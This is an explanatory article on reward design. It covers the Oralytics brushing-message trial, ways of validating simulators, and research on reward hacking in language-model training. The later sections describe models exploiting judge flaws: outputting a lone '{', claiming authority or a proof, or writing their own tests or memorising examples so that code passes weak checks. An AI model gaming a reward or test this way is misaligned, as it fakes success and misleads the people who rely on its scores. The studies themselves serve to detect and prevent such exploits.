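where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. B̄ is the user's average brushing quality over the last 14 decision times, and Ā is the share of those times at which the user got a message. Both averages give more weight to recent times, so the latest counts for 11% and the oldest for 4%. The two cost parameters, ξ₁ and ξ₂, are in the same units as Q. With both set to 100, a message has these costs.

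| Recent messages | User brushes poorly (B̄ of 111 or less) | User brushes well (B̄ above 111) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time or less | 0 | 0 |
| Over 50%, up to 80% | 0 | 100 |
| Over 80% | 100 | 200 |

Good brushers incur the cost sooner because the team believed they would be quicker to find messages annoying.

The theory of sequential decisions justifies including a penalty, C, for sending messages. Over the long run, a message is worth sending if it adds more brushing now than it loses later. An ordinary bandit treats the future loss as zero. With the penalty in its reward, it compares the immediate gain with C, so C acts as an estimate of the future loss, set by hand.

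A penalty of 100 seconds per message is close to a ban. A user who averages 120 seconds can gain at most 60 before reaching the cap, which isn't enough to offset the penalty. But the agent would follow the ban only loosely, because it fits a linear model to the rewards, which blurs the sharp thresholds, and because in the simulations it always kept at least a 10% chance of sending.

HeartSteps, an earlier system that used reinforcement learning to encourage physical activity, also adjusted for delayed effects. Trella and colleagues note that its adjustment depended only on past messages, whereas theirs also depends on how well the user has been brushing. They add that the HeartSteps developers didn't test the adjustment in a simulator with delayed effects or give explicit advice on choosing its settings.

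### Simulating 72 users

For the 2022 simulations, the Oralytics team fitted a separate model to each of the 13 people with suitable brushing records from an earlier study, ROBAS 3. Because 48% of the recorded sessions had no brushing, each model has two parts. One gives the probability that the person brushes at all, and the other gives the brushing quality if they do. Both parts depend on factors such as the time of day, the day of the week and the previous day's brushing.

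To simulate a trial, the team drew 72 users from the 13 models, so each real person appeared five or six times on average. Four users joined each week, and each stayed for 140 decision times over 70 days. No simulated user quit or deleted the app, although high dropout in such studies was one reason for the cost term.

Nobody in ROBAS 3 had received messages, so the team had to assume what effects messages would have. It randomly drew an effect size for each user, centred on the average influence of the other factors in the models. It also assumed that a message never makes the next brushing worse.

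But the simulated users could tire of messages. When a user met either condition in the cost formula, the program multiplied the effect size of later messages by a number E. After a week it checked again, and restored the original effect if the agent was sending fewer messages or multiplied by E a second time if not. The team ran three versions, with E at 0.8, 0.5 and 0. At 0.5, an effect size of 0.6 would fall to 0.3 and then to 0.15 under constant messaging. At 0, messages would have no effect until the user recovered.

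The team then tried a grid of values for ξ₁ and ξ₂, averaging 100 simulated trials for each pair in each version. It judged each pair by the average user's total brushing quality and by the total at the 25th percentile, which shows how users with poor results fared. Both criteria use Q without the cost, so they allow a fair comparison between different rewards.

The reward with no cost term did worst in all six comparisons (three versions, two criteria). The best parameter values were less consistent. Higher costs did better when users tired more severely. At E = 0.8, the best ξ₁ for the average user was zero, because the benefit of extra messages outweighed the mild fatigue. Zero was also the best ξ₁ for users at the 25th percentile, who rarely brushed well enough for that cost to apply. The team planned to set both parameters to 100, as a compromise between average and worse-off users.

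The result for the zero-cost reward is weaker evidence than it looks. The cost term penalized messages under exactly the conditions that made the simulated users tire of them, with the same thresholds of 111, 0.5 and 0.8. Messages had no other drawback, so an agent trained without a cost term was likely to send too many, and adding one with those thresholds was bound to help. A harder test would have included some users who tired after receiving messages 30% of the time and others who never tired.

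### What happened in the trial

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024, with 79 participants for 70 days each. Its reward, given in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024), has the same form as the 2022 design. The cost parameters may differ from the planned values of 100, because the team had said it would reconsider them as more data arrived, and ROBAS 3 later grew to 31 users. In *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also list these parameters among the decisions they made by simulation.

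By then the team had run a pilot in which people did receive messages. It had only nine participants for 35 days, which was too little data to build a new simulator, so the team used it mainly to set the agent's starting beliefs. The team still largely had to assume what effect messages would have in the simulator.

Participants in the trial got a message in about a third of the half-days. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the upper quartile of Ā, the share of recent half-days with a message, was about 45%. If the trial kept the 2022 thresholds, the penalty for messaging started at 50%, so it applied to at most a quarter of decisions. The penalty may have discouraged heavy messaging, or the agent may have estimated little benefit from messages anyway. Every participant had the same reward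 function, so the trial can't separate these explanations or show whether the penalty improved brushing.

Trella and colleagues checked whether the agent had learned anything. They refitted the simulator to 72 participants' trial data, removed the benefit of messages in one type of situation, and reran the trial 500 times to see what the agent would appear to learn by chance. Two of the real agent's apparent lessons went beyond what chance produced. One was that evening messages helped poor brushers who had received few messages and hadn't opened the app the day before. The other was that morning messages were ineffective for people who already brushed well, had received several messages and had opened the app. A third, about poor brushers in the morning, looked like chance. They examined 16 situations, so one or two of the positive findings could also be luck.

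The simulations also left out a problem that occurred in the trial, where messages often arrived after the participant had brushed. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days in which a participant both received a message and brushed. The app had scheduled messages using the brushing times people gave at enrolment, which were often wrong. A late message can annoy someone without improving the brushing it was meant for, so the simulator probably overstated the benefit of sending messages.

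The trial also had technical failures. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that the learning algorithm crashed twice and that a fault early in the trial gave some participants blank message schedules. During the crashes, the app used a backup schedule stored on each phone. A team can add failures like these to a simulator by dropping or delaying some of the agent's messages.

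The team left the main health analysis out of its 2024 account for later, and doesn't appear to have published it since. A second trial is under way, which MedPath, a site that summarises trial registrations, describes as using reinforcement learning to adjust how often people get messages. Gullapalli and colleagues, who are running the system, instead describe a fixed 50% chance of a message in each half-day, with an adaptive method choosing the time. If their description is right, the second trial won't test the cost term either.

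### Two mistakes when watching a trained agent

In the rollout method, designers train an agent on a reward and observe what it does. This is the most direct check of a reward, but it can lead them to reject a good one or approve a bad one.

A good reward can look bad because training failed. The Oralytics trial, for example, provides 10,080 decisions (72 users with 140 each). Brushing quality in the ROBAS 3 data had a standard deviation of about 75 seconds. If the agent sent messages half the time and the sessions were independent, the margin of error on a message's average effect would be about 3 seconds even at the end of the trial. An agent with a perfect reward could still fail to find a 2-second benefit. The team can check for this by giving the agent ten times as many simulated users. If the policy becomes good, the problem was a shortage of data.

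A bad reward function can look good in a simulator that never exposes its flaw. If simulated users never tired of messages, a penalty for sending them would only discourage useful ones, and the reward without it should score best. The agent could then do very well in simulation and be released to people who start ignoring it after two weeks. Longer training in the same simulator wouldn't reveal the problem.

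#### Tuning a reward to one algorithm

Repeatedly adjusting a reward after watching the agent creates another problem, which Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They asked 30 reinforcement-learning experts to design a reward for the food-and-water world described earlier by choosing a value for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The experts could train an agent, look at the results and revise the values until they were satisfied.

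One of them was the expert mentioned earlier, who dropped a reward and settled on another that did far worse with the same algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting because trial and error had fitted the reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, and the reward did not carry over to others.

They also found that experts tended to judge each situation on its own, although the agent maximises total reward. Suppose a designer gives 1 point per step for being fed and watered, 0.8 for being watered but hungry, and 0 otherwise. An agent that walks between food and water and is both fed and watered half the time averages 0.5 points per step. One that stays beside the water and never eats averages 0.8, so the agent learns not to eat, even though each value seems reasonable.

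If a team changes its algorithm before release, it should rerun the simulator comparison of reward functions, including the ones it rejected earlier. For example, between the 2022 simulations and the trial, the Oralytics developers gave their agent new starting beliefs, a new input (whether the user had opened the app the day before) and a smoother rule for turning its estimates into probabilities.

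### Testing the simulator

The first test is whether the simulator can predict existing results that the team did not use to build it. Trella and colleagues found that their refitted simulator produced no brushing in 47.3% of sessions, against 47.7% in the trial, and an average quality of 131.2 seconds when people did brush, against 131.5. However, they had fitted the simulator to the same data, so close averages were expected. For individual sessions, the simulated quality differed from the real quality by 48 seconds on average. A stricter test would be to fit the models to the first 35 days and predict the last 35.

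Running more simulations doesn't fix an inaccurate simulator. The same team used 500 simulated trials to compare an agent that learned from everyone's data with agents that each learned from one person. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with shared data and 69.4 without. The standard errors were 0.05, so the difference is clear within the simulator. But it is only 0.3 seconds, and a small error in the assumed effect of messages could reverse it.

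The simulator must predict how people respond to the agent's actions, as well as how they ordinarily behave, because the choice of reward depends on those responses. A simulator built from ROBAS 3 could reproduce everyone's brushing perfectly and still be wrong about how messages affect it. The best evidence comes from past experiments in which groups received different treatments. The team can simulate each group and check whether the simulator identifies the treatment that worked best.

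Gullapalli and colleagues provide a rare comparison of simulated and live results, though it covers message timing rather than rewards. Their method predicts when each person will brush and schedules the message before then, leaving a wider margin when the prediction is uncertain. They measured how often the scheduled time fell within a given number of hours before brushing. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with using the times people gave at enrolment.

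| Hours allowed | Applied to records of the first trial | Simulator | First 20 people to finish the second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +1 | −7 |
| 2 | +8 | +3 | +4 |
| 3 | +10 | +7 | +10 |
| 4 | +15 | +10 | +13 |
| 5 | +18 | +14 | +14 |

The paper describes the live results as consistent with the earlier ones, which is fair at two hours and above. At one hour, both offline methods predicted a small gain, but the live result was a loss, though not a statistically significant one. One likely reason is that the offline tests allowed a different safety margin for each row, while a live system has to use one setting. The live comparison may also overstate the new method's benefit, since some people probably brushed because a message had just arrived at the new time.

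The second test is to change the simulator's assumptions and check whether the ranking stays the same. Gullapalli and colleagues ran three versions in which messages had different effects on when people brushed. With five hours allowed, both of their adaptive methods beat the enrolment times in every version, by 12 to 16 points. Which adaptive method did better varied between versions, and the two were never more than 2 points apart. The simulations therefore support adaptive timing but give little reason to prefer either method.

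When a ranking changes, the team knows which assumption to investigate. Suppose the booking app's simulator gives these invented figures for bookings per 1,000 users over eight weeks.

| How quickly users tire of messages | Reward that leads to daily messages | Reward that leads to three messages a week |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 45 |
| Slowly | 50 | 44 |
| Quickly | 30 | 42 |

Daily messages do better in two of the three versions and have the higher average, but the average weights the three versions equally, and nobody has established that they are equally likely. The team could send daily messages to one small random group and three a week to another, then compare how quickly each group stops responding. If it can't run that experiment, the second reward is the safer choice because its result varies by only 3 bookings across the three versions, compared with 30 for the first.

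## Predicting which flaws in a reward a language model will exploit

Simulating users helps little when the agent writes text, because nobody can model how people would respond to everything a language model might write. Teams instead use another model to score each answer. The trained model tends to learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes, so a team comparing candidate rewards needs to predict which mistakes it would exploit.

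### How one model scores another

The scoring model is either a reward model fitted to people's preferences or a language model acting as judge. A judge often checks the answer against a reference solution or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the judge estimates the probabilities that the answer meets them as 0.9, 0.4 and 1.0. The reward is the weighted average, (5 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 1.0)/10 = 0.77.

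A common training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) uses these scores as follows.

1. Sample eight answers to each of 32 prompts, which makes 256 answers.
2. Have the judge score every answer.
3. Subtract the average score of the eight answers to the same prompt, and divide by their standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Make answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

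The judge scores 76,800 answers in 300 training steps of 256 answers each. If the judge wrongly accepts some odd kind of answer, the model may eventually produce one, and each reward makes the model more likely to do it again. Some judges mark a maths answer correct when it consists of a single "{" or the words "Thought process:".

### Low error and high regret

Regret is the gap in true reward between the best possible policy and the trained one. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough average error on the test data guarantees low regret. But it also proves that for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic test sets on which a reward model can achieve that error and still produce a policy with high regret. Penalising the policy for drifting from the starting model does not remove the problem.

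A judge's test accuracy weights each mistake by how common it is in the test data, but training changes how common it is. Suppose a judge grades 10,000 test answers and gets only one wrong, a lone "{". Its accuracy is 99.99%, but a model trained on this judge can earn full reward by writing "{" every time, without solving anything.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often such failures happen. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why many errors do no harm. In policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO, an answer's influence is proportional to its probability. If two rewards differ only on answers that the starting model almost never gives, training on either one leads to nearly the same policy. Their proof requires the starting probability of those answers to be below

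2ε/(Δ·exp(10B²T))

where ε is the permitted difference between the two policies, Δ is the largest difference between the rewards, B is the largest size of an answer's feature vector and T is the training time. With ε = 0.05, Δ = 2 and B = T = 1, the limit is about 2 in a million, and it shrinks exponentially with longer training. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use for long runs, and the proof assumes a much simpler model than a real one. It does explain why the same flaw can be harmless for one starting model and serious for another.

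Shang and colleagues also show that some errors in a reward help a model learn. If a model writes half-right programs far more often than right ones, rewarding the half-right ones can leave it stuck writing them. Giving those programs no reward understates their quality, but the model may learn faster.

A reward can fit its training data perfectly and still fail. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a small example in which the training comparisons partly reflect how useful a state is for reaching later rewards. The learned reward minimises its training loss, but the policy that maximises this reward earns an average true reward of −1 per step. The best achievable average is 0.75 when the example's parameters are set to ε = 0.1 and M = 10.

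### Whether benchmarks predict results after training

Teams usually compare reward models on benchmarks of fixed examples. Most prompts in *RewardBench 2* come with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model has to score the good one highest. Random guessing is right 25% of the time. Like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the benchmark tests whether a reward orders existing examples correctly.

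Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested whether these scores predict anything useful. They first had a language model write 16 answers to each question and used each of 113 reward models to pick the best. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it picked. They then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the same starting model separately on 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability. The table shows four of the 17.

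| Reward model | Benchmark score | Picking the best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different base model from the policy | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Same model family as the policy | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Same model family, poor training settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking answers but barely improved the policy, while another that scored 23 points lower raised the policy's average by about 6 points. Malik and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Five of the 17 reward models either came from a different base model than the policy or learned from different prompts, and all five did worse in training than expected from their benchmark scores.

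Without the three reward models trained on reversed preferences, the correlation between benchmark score and result after training is about −0.72. Most of that correlation comes from the five mismatched models. Among the nine well-matched ones, results after training ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7, although benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7. The benchmark can therefore rule out a very bad reward model but can't rank the decent ones. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of using the high scorer directly.

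Picking the best of 16 answers is an easier test for a reward model than training, because it only has to score answers that the starting model writes. Training moves the policy towards answers that score well, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those in the benchmark.

Other studies also find weak links between benchmark scores and results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether rewards match individual users' preferences, and its rank correlation with results after PPO was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two alternatives. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy measure to count harmful errors more heavily, which typically improved the correlation, but the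 correlation could still be weak.

Robot researchers have the same difficulty. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared offline scores with real training results for 15 pairs of a reward and a task. The correlations were 0.40 and 0.24, neither statistically significant. The offline scores did reveal one broken reward for a cup-stacking task, which gave about half the maximum score before the robot had moved any cups. Training on it cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5%.

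#### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Two judges can prefer the same answer for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who froze during a presentation and wants support. A judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but its stated reason is that the reply uses bullet points. A model trained on this judge could learn to write bullet points instead of being kind.

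Lai and colleagues compared two judges that scored 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2. They trained the same model with each judge, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests, the model trained with the lower-scoring judge kept improving, while the other model's performance collapsed. When the lower-scoring judge reached a correct verdict, its reasons failed to match a reference explanation 20% of the time, compared with 37% for the other judge.

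Comparing one pair of judges isn't enough to establish that bad reasons caused the collapse, and a third language model graded the reasons. However, Lai and colleagues also trained judges to give sound reasons as well as correct verdicts, and models trained using those judges did better across several kinds of task. Reading a sample of a judge's explanations is a sensible check that a team can do before any training.

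#### When to stop training

Which of two judges is better can also depend on how long the team trains the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a specially trained judge reached a peak quality rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the judge was rated 542. The specially trained judge was therefore the worse choice for a team stopping at step 460, although it was the better one for a team stopping at the peak. These ratings came from a separate evaluation, and the reward alone may not show when the decline begins.

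Scores on fixed examples do sometimes predict which judge will train the better policy. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a large judge that writes out its verdicts with a much smaller one whose verdicts come from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. On fixed science answers, the small judge scored 0.835 for agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts, and the large one scored 0.609. The policy trained with the small judge also reached a higher rubric score, 0.643 compared with 0.594. The gap on fixed examples was large here, whereas the failures above mostly involve judges with similar scores or a mismatch with the policy.

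### Exposure

A list of a judge's mistakes doesn't show which one a model will exploit. For that, a team also needs to know how often the starting model makes each mistake's kind of answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in a measure called exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the starting model's answers that follow the flawed pattern, and f is the share of those answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure, N × p × f, is the expected number of rewards per step for answers that follow the pattern at the start of training.

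In one run with 256 answers per step, neither of the two leading patterns contained any maths. One was an answer claiming that "advanced algorithms" had shown it to be correct, and the other was an answer claiming that some theorems proved it.

| Pattern | Share of starting answers | Judge accepts | Rewarded answers per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims authority | 2.16% | 61% | 256 × 0.0216 × 0.61 = 3.37 |
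| Claims a proof | 0.39% | 90% | 256 × 0.0039 × 0.90 = 0.90 |

The judge's error rate alone would predict that the model exploits the claim of a proof first. Exposure predicts the claim of authority, because the model tries it more than five times as often. The model did exploit the claim of authority first.

#### How they tested it

Lyu and colleagues trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems with whole-number answers, using a judge's verdict as the only reward. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each of 14 known patterns on 471 problems. They also sampled 4,000 answers from each starting model on each set of problems, about 5% of the number generated in one training run.

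Only 19 of the starting model's 174,760 answers matched any of the patterns, so total exposure would be below 0.03 even if the judge accepted all 19. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to a short round of fine-tuning before the main training. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples, and they rotated these amounts between runs so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how easily it fooled the judge.

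The researchers did 36 main runs. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, easy or hard problems, and three starting models. Nine more used three new judges on hard problems, and three were controls with nothing planted. Every ten steps, the researchers tested the model on 100 problems, twice each. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers that followed it had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two tests in a row.

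The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest judge error rate in only 6. In 5 of the 12, that pattern had neither the highest error rate nor the highest starting frequency.

The 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three fine-tuned models. The later tests are more convincing because Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training and chose cases where exposure disagreed with a simpler measure. In four runs, they repeated an earlier run but used a rule to block one pattern. In six others, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The table shows how often each measure correctly predicted which pattern the model exploited first.

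| Measure | Main runs with exploitation (12) | One pattern blocked (4) | Two patterns planted (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Judge's error rate alone | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Starting frequency alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The six runs with two planted patterns were also fairly easy tests of exposure, because Lyu and colleagues trained a model only if its top pattern had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the runner-up, so none of them was a near-tie.

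They also predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, it began at roughly step 281 / exposure^1.03, so doubling the exposure about halves the number of steps before exploitation begins. For the example run, this formula gives step 81, with a 90% range from 43 to 151. The model began exploiting the pattern at step 50. In all six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began within the predicted range but earlier than the central estimate.

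#### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time. On easy ones, which it solved 76% of the time, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never took hold. The explanation is in step 3 of GRPO, which compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. If the judge accepts a share q of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

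√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

Training reinforces a fake answer more strongly on a hard problem, where it may be the only answer rewarded, than on an easy one, where several correct answers are rewarded too. When only one answer in eight is accepted, its advantage is 2.47, compared with 0.54 for each answer when six are accepted. In the actual runs, an accepted fake had an advantage about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

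In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the model exploited a flaw on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. A team should still measure exposure on its hardest prompts.

The one wrong prediction has a related cause. Lyu and colleagues expected the model to exploit a fake system message that the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge already accepted 26% of the model's ordinary answers, so the fake message had almost no advantage over an honest attempt. They propose a second score that subtracts the acceptance rate for ordinary answers from the rate for the pattern. This score better separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones across the easy and hard problems, though its prediction for this run was also wrong.

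#### Using exposure to compare judges

A team can use exposure to compare candidate rewards by keeping the starting model fixed and changing the judge. For two of the judges, choosing by accuracy would have meant picking the worse reward. One had been fine-tuned from the other to check maths answers, and it was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% compared with 93.3%). But it accepted "{" 63% of the time, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

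In the first 24 runs, the model exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92. Lyu and colleagues used this threshold to predict whether exploitation would occur in each of the nine runs with new judges, and they were right about eight. The threshold depends on their model, algorithm and 300-step limit, so another team would have to find its own.

#### What exposure misses

Exposure describes the starting model, so it predicts the first pattern exploited but not the later ones. In the example run, the claim of a proof appeared 20 steps after the claim of authority and had replaced it by step 300, although its exposure at the start was only 0.9. Similar replacements happened in two more of the four runs in which the planted pattern with the lower exposure fooled the judge more often. Once the first pattern appears in most answers, the average acceptance rate rises to match that pattern's,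 and another pattern can spread only if the judge accepts it even more often. If a team fixes only the flaw with the highest exposure, another flaw that the judge accepts more readily could therefore still ruin a long run.

The evidence also comes from one small model, one kind of maths problem and runs of 300 steps. In the main runs, planting the patterns meant replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the controls without planting showed no exploitation. The study therefore tests which flaw a model exploits when it can already exploit several, and provides less evidence about how it first learns to exploit one. A larger model might also discover a pattern that isn't on the list of 14, and nobody can calculate the exposure of an unknown pattern.

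### SimHack

Exposure does not account for changes in the training procedure, which also affect when exploitation begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that a model with a higher initial rate of cheating could take longer to reach the point where cheating dominated its answers. Changing the order of the prompts, the learning rate or the number of answers per prompt also changed how long this took, even with the same starting model. They built a simulator that predicts when at least half of a model's answers will be cheating.

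The models learned to solve programming problems. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled, plus 3 if it passed either a full set of hidden tests or a weaker check. The weaker check was a deliberate loophole. The model could write its own test function and pass it in one version, or memorise the examples shown in the problem in the other.

SimHack stores three probabilities for each problem: that the answer will be correct, that it will be a cheat, and that it will be anything else. It uses these instead of running a language model during simulation. The simulation then repeats these steps.

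1. Pick the problems that the training plan schedules for this step.
2. Draw the planned number of answers from each problem's three probabilities.
3. Compare the rewards within each problem, as GRPO does.
4. Update the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the current batch.

In simplified form, the update is

S′ ∝ α × S + β

where S is the table of probabilities, α strengthens or weakens existing habits and β introduces new ones. SimHack learns from real training runs how α and β depend on the sampled answers. This lets a successful cheat on one problem raise the chance of cheating on others.

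#### The eight unseen recipes

A training recipe here means a starting model, an order of prompts and settings such as the learning rate. Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then used it to predict the results of eight recipes for a model with 4 billion parameters, simulating each recipe 100 times. They had also done ten actual training runs with each recipe, but they used none of those runs to make the predictions.

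| Method | Average error in the median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

If cheating typically took over at step 100, an 11% error would mean predicting step 89 or 111. A simulator could predict the onset of cheating better than real runs because onset varies a lot between runs of the same recipe. The median of five real runs is therefore a noisy guide to the other five, while 100 simulations average out much of that noise.

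One recipe had zero error for both methods, probably because cheating never took over and every run received the same end-of-training value. Excluding that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%. The eight recipes are also similar, differing mostly in the order of prompts or the number of answers.

SimHack can also help a team choose a training recipe. Deng and colleagues simulated hand-designed prompt orders and used the results to pick four for actual training. On average, cheating became dominant 96.6% later than under four standard orders. Some of the standard orders were poor choices, such as starting with the problems where cheating was most likely, so the gain over a sensible default is probably smaller. They didn't train on the orders they rejected, so it's also unclear how much the simulator added to the designers' own judgement.

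The ten small runs took about 133 GPU hours and one run of the larger model took about 49, so SimHack saves training time once it replaces three of the larger runs. But the team also has to estimate the starting probabilities, for which Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about a million in total. A typical run of the larger model generates around 50,000. Producing answers takes less compute than training on them, but the amount isn't negligible.

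#### From recipes to rewards

Every run with a given loophole used the same reward, so SimHack compares ways of training on one reward. Deng and colleagues did not test using it to choose between rewards. A team could try this by substituting another reward formula in the third simulation step, but α and β come from runs under the old reward and may be wrong under the new one. The team could check this by fitting the simulator to runs with one reward and testing whether it predicts runs with another.

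The loopholes also have to be known in advance, because a detector must label each answer as correct, cheating or other. If the model finds a new way to cheat that the detector misses, the simulator will count those answers as correct or other and can't predict how the cheating will spread.

### Previewing the policy a new reward would produce

Another method compares rewards directly by approximating the model that each would produce. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, start from several models that share the same starting point but have each been through training on a different reward. They combine these models according to

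π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × Π [πₖ(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]^αₖ

Here π₀ is the starting model, πₖ is the model trained on reward k, and αₖ is its weight. Suppose the starting model gives an answer a probability of 1%, one trained model gives it 4%, and another gives it 1%. If both weights are 0.5, the result is 1% × √4 × √1 = 2%, before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The method finds the weights by scoring a small sample of answers with the new reward and fitting the old rewards, or the changes in the trained models' probabilities, to those scores.

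The formula is exact in theory if the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones and training reaches the best policy for each. Companies often change the mix of signals in a reward, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew. On maths problems with rewards for correctness and length, the combined model's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of that of a model trained on the new mix, and its average answer length was within 15 tokens (short pieces of text).

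A reward that isn't a mix of the old ones is harder to preview. Hamidieh and colleagues calculate a coverage score that measures how well the existing models' changes explain the new reward on answers held back from the fitting. Of 23 previews with high coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of 27 with low coverage. A preview failed if it neither achieved half of the real reward gain nor came closer to the trained model than the starting model was. Most of these experiments used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

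High coverage doesn't rule out a rare exploit, because the sample of answers may not contain it. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this and have not tested whether their method predicts such failures. A team could still generate a few thousand answers from each preview, look for strange ones that score well, and add their patterns to the list whose exposure it measures.

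## How reviewers choose from summaries

After the checks and predictions, a team may have a few candidates left, each with different gains and losses. People have to decide how many opt-outs an extra booking is worth, because no estimate can settle that. They work from an outcome summary, which is a table, chart or set of clips showing each candidate's predicted results.

Suppose two candidates for the booking app, P and Q, have reached this stage. About 80% of users are returning customers and 20% are new. The team predicts these (invented) changes from the current system, with 95% margins of error.

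| Per 1,000 users over 30 days | Current system | Change under P | Change under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings, all users | 10.0 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +1.0 ± 0.6 |
| Bookings, returning users | 11.0 | +3.0 ± 0.7 | +1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Bookings, new users | 6.0 | −1.5 ± 1.2 | +1.0 ± 1.2 |
| Opt-outs, all users (limit of 4) | 3.0 | +0.8 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.4 |
| Opt-outs, returning users | 2.5 | 0.0 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.4 |
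| Opt-outs, new users | 5.0 | +4.0 ± 1.2 | 0.0 ± 1.2 |

A reviewer who saw only the two rows for all users would probably choose P. It brings twice the extra bookings, and its 3.8 opt-outs are within the limit of 4. The other rows show that all of P's gain comes from returning customers. New users would book less than they do now, and 9 in 1,000 instead of 5 would switch notifications off. Given the margin of error, P's overall opt-out rate could also be as high as 4.2, which is above the limit.

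The summary has the same rows for both candidates, and each figure is a change from the current system, since keeping that system is always an option. The margins are included so that reviewers don't read too much into small gains. For example, Q's extra booking among new users could be anything from −0.2 to +2.2. The team should choose a few user groups before it sees any results, because comparing many groups will turn up some differences by chance.

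Reviewers also need to know where each figure came from. An estimate from a randomised log deserves more trust than one from a simulator whose builders had to guess how people respond to messages.

The summary should include examples, such as the messages each policy would send to ten real users, because numbers can't show what the messages are like. If the examples showed that P got its extra bookings by warning people that their boilers might be unsafe, a reviewer could reject it regardless of its booking rate.

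### Pinterest's frontier

Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, shows its decision makers a chart of the available trade-offs. For each request, its home feed ranks about 2,000 images by a weighted sum of a model's predictions of how the user might respond to each one. Staff used to choose the weights through repeated live tests, which often took weeks or months. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses the weights separately for each request.

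The system controls two weights, which together determine almost 90% of an image's score. One is for saves, and the other is for related-image views, which occur when the app shows a user an image in the context of a related one. Each weight can take seven values, so there are 49 settings.

1. For 1.25% of requests, pick one of the 49 settings at random. Record whether the user saved anything and whether a related-image view followed.
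2. Use 14 days of these records to train a model that predicts the probability of each result for any user and setting.
3. For each request, choose the setting with the highest value of α × (probability of a view) + (1 − α) × (probability of a save), where α is between 0 and 1.
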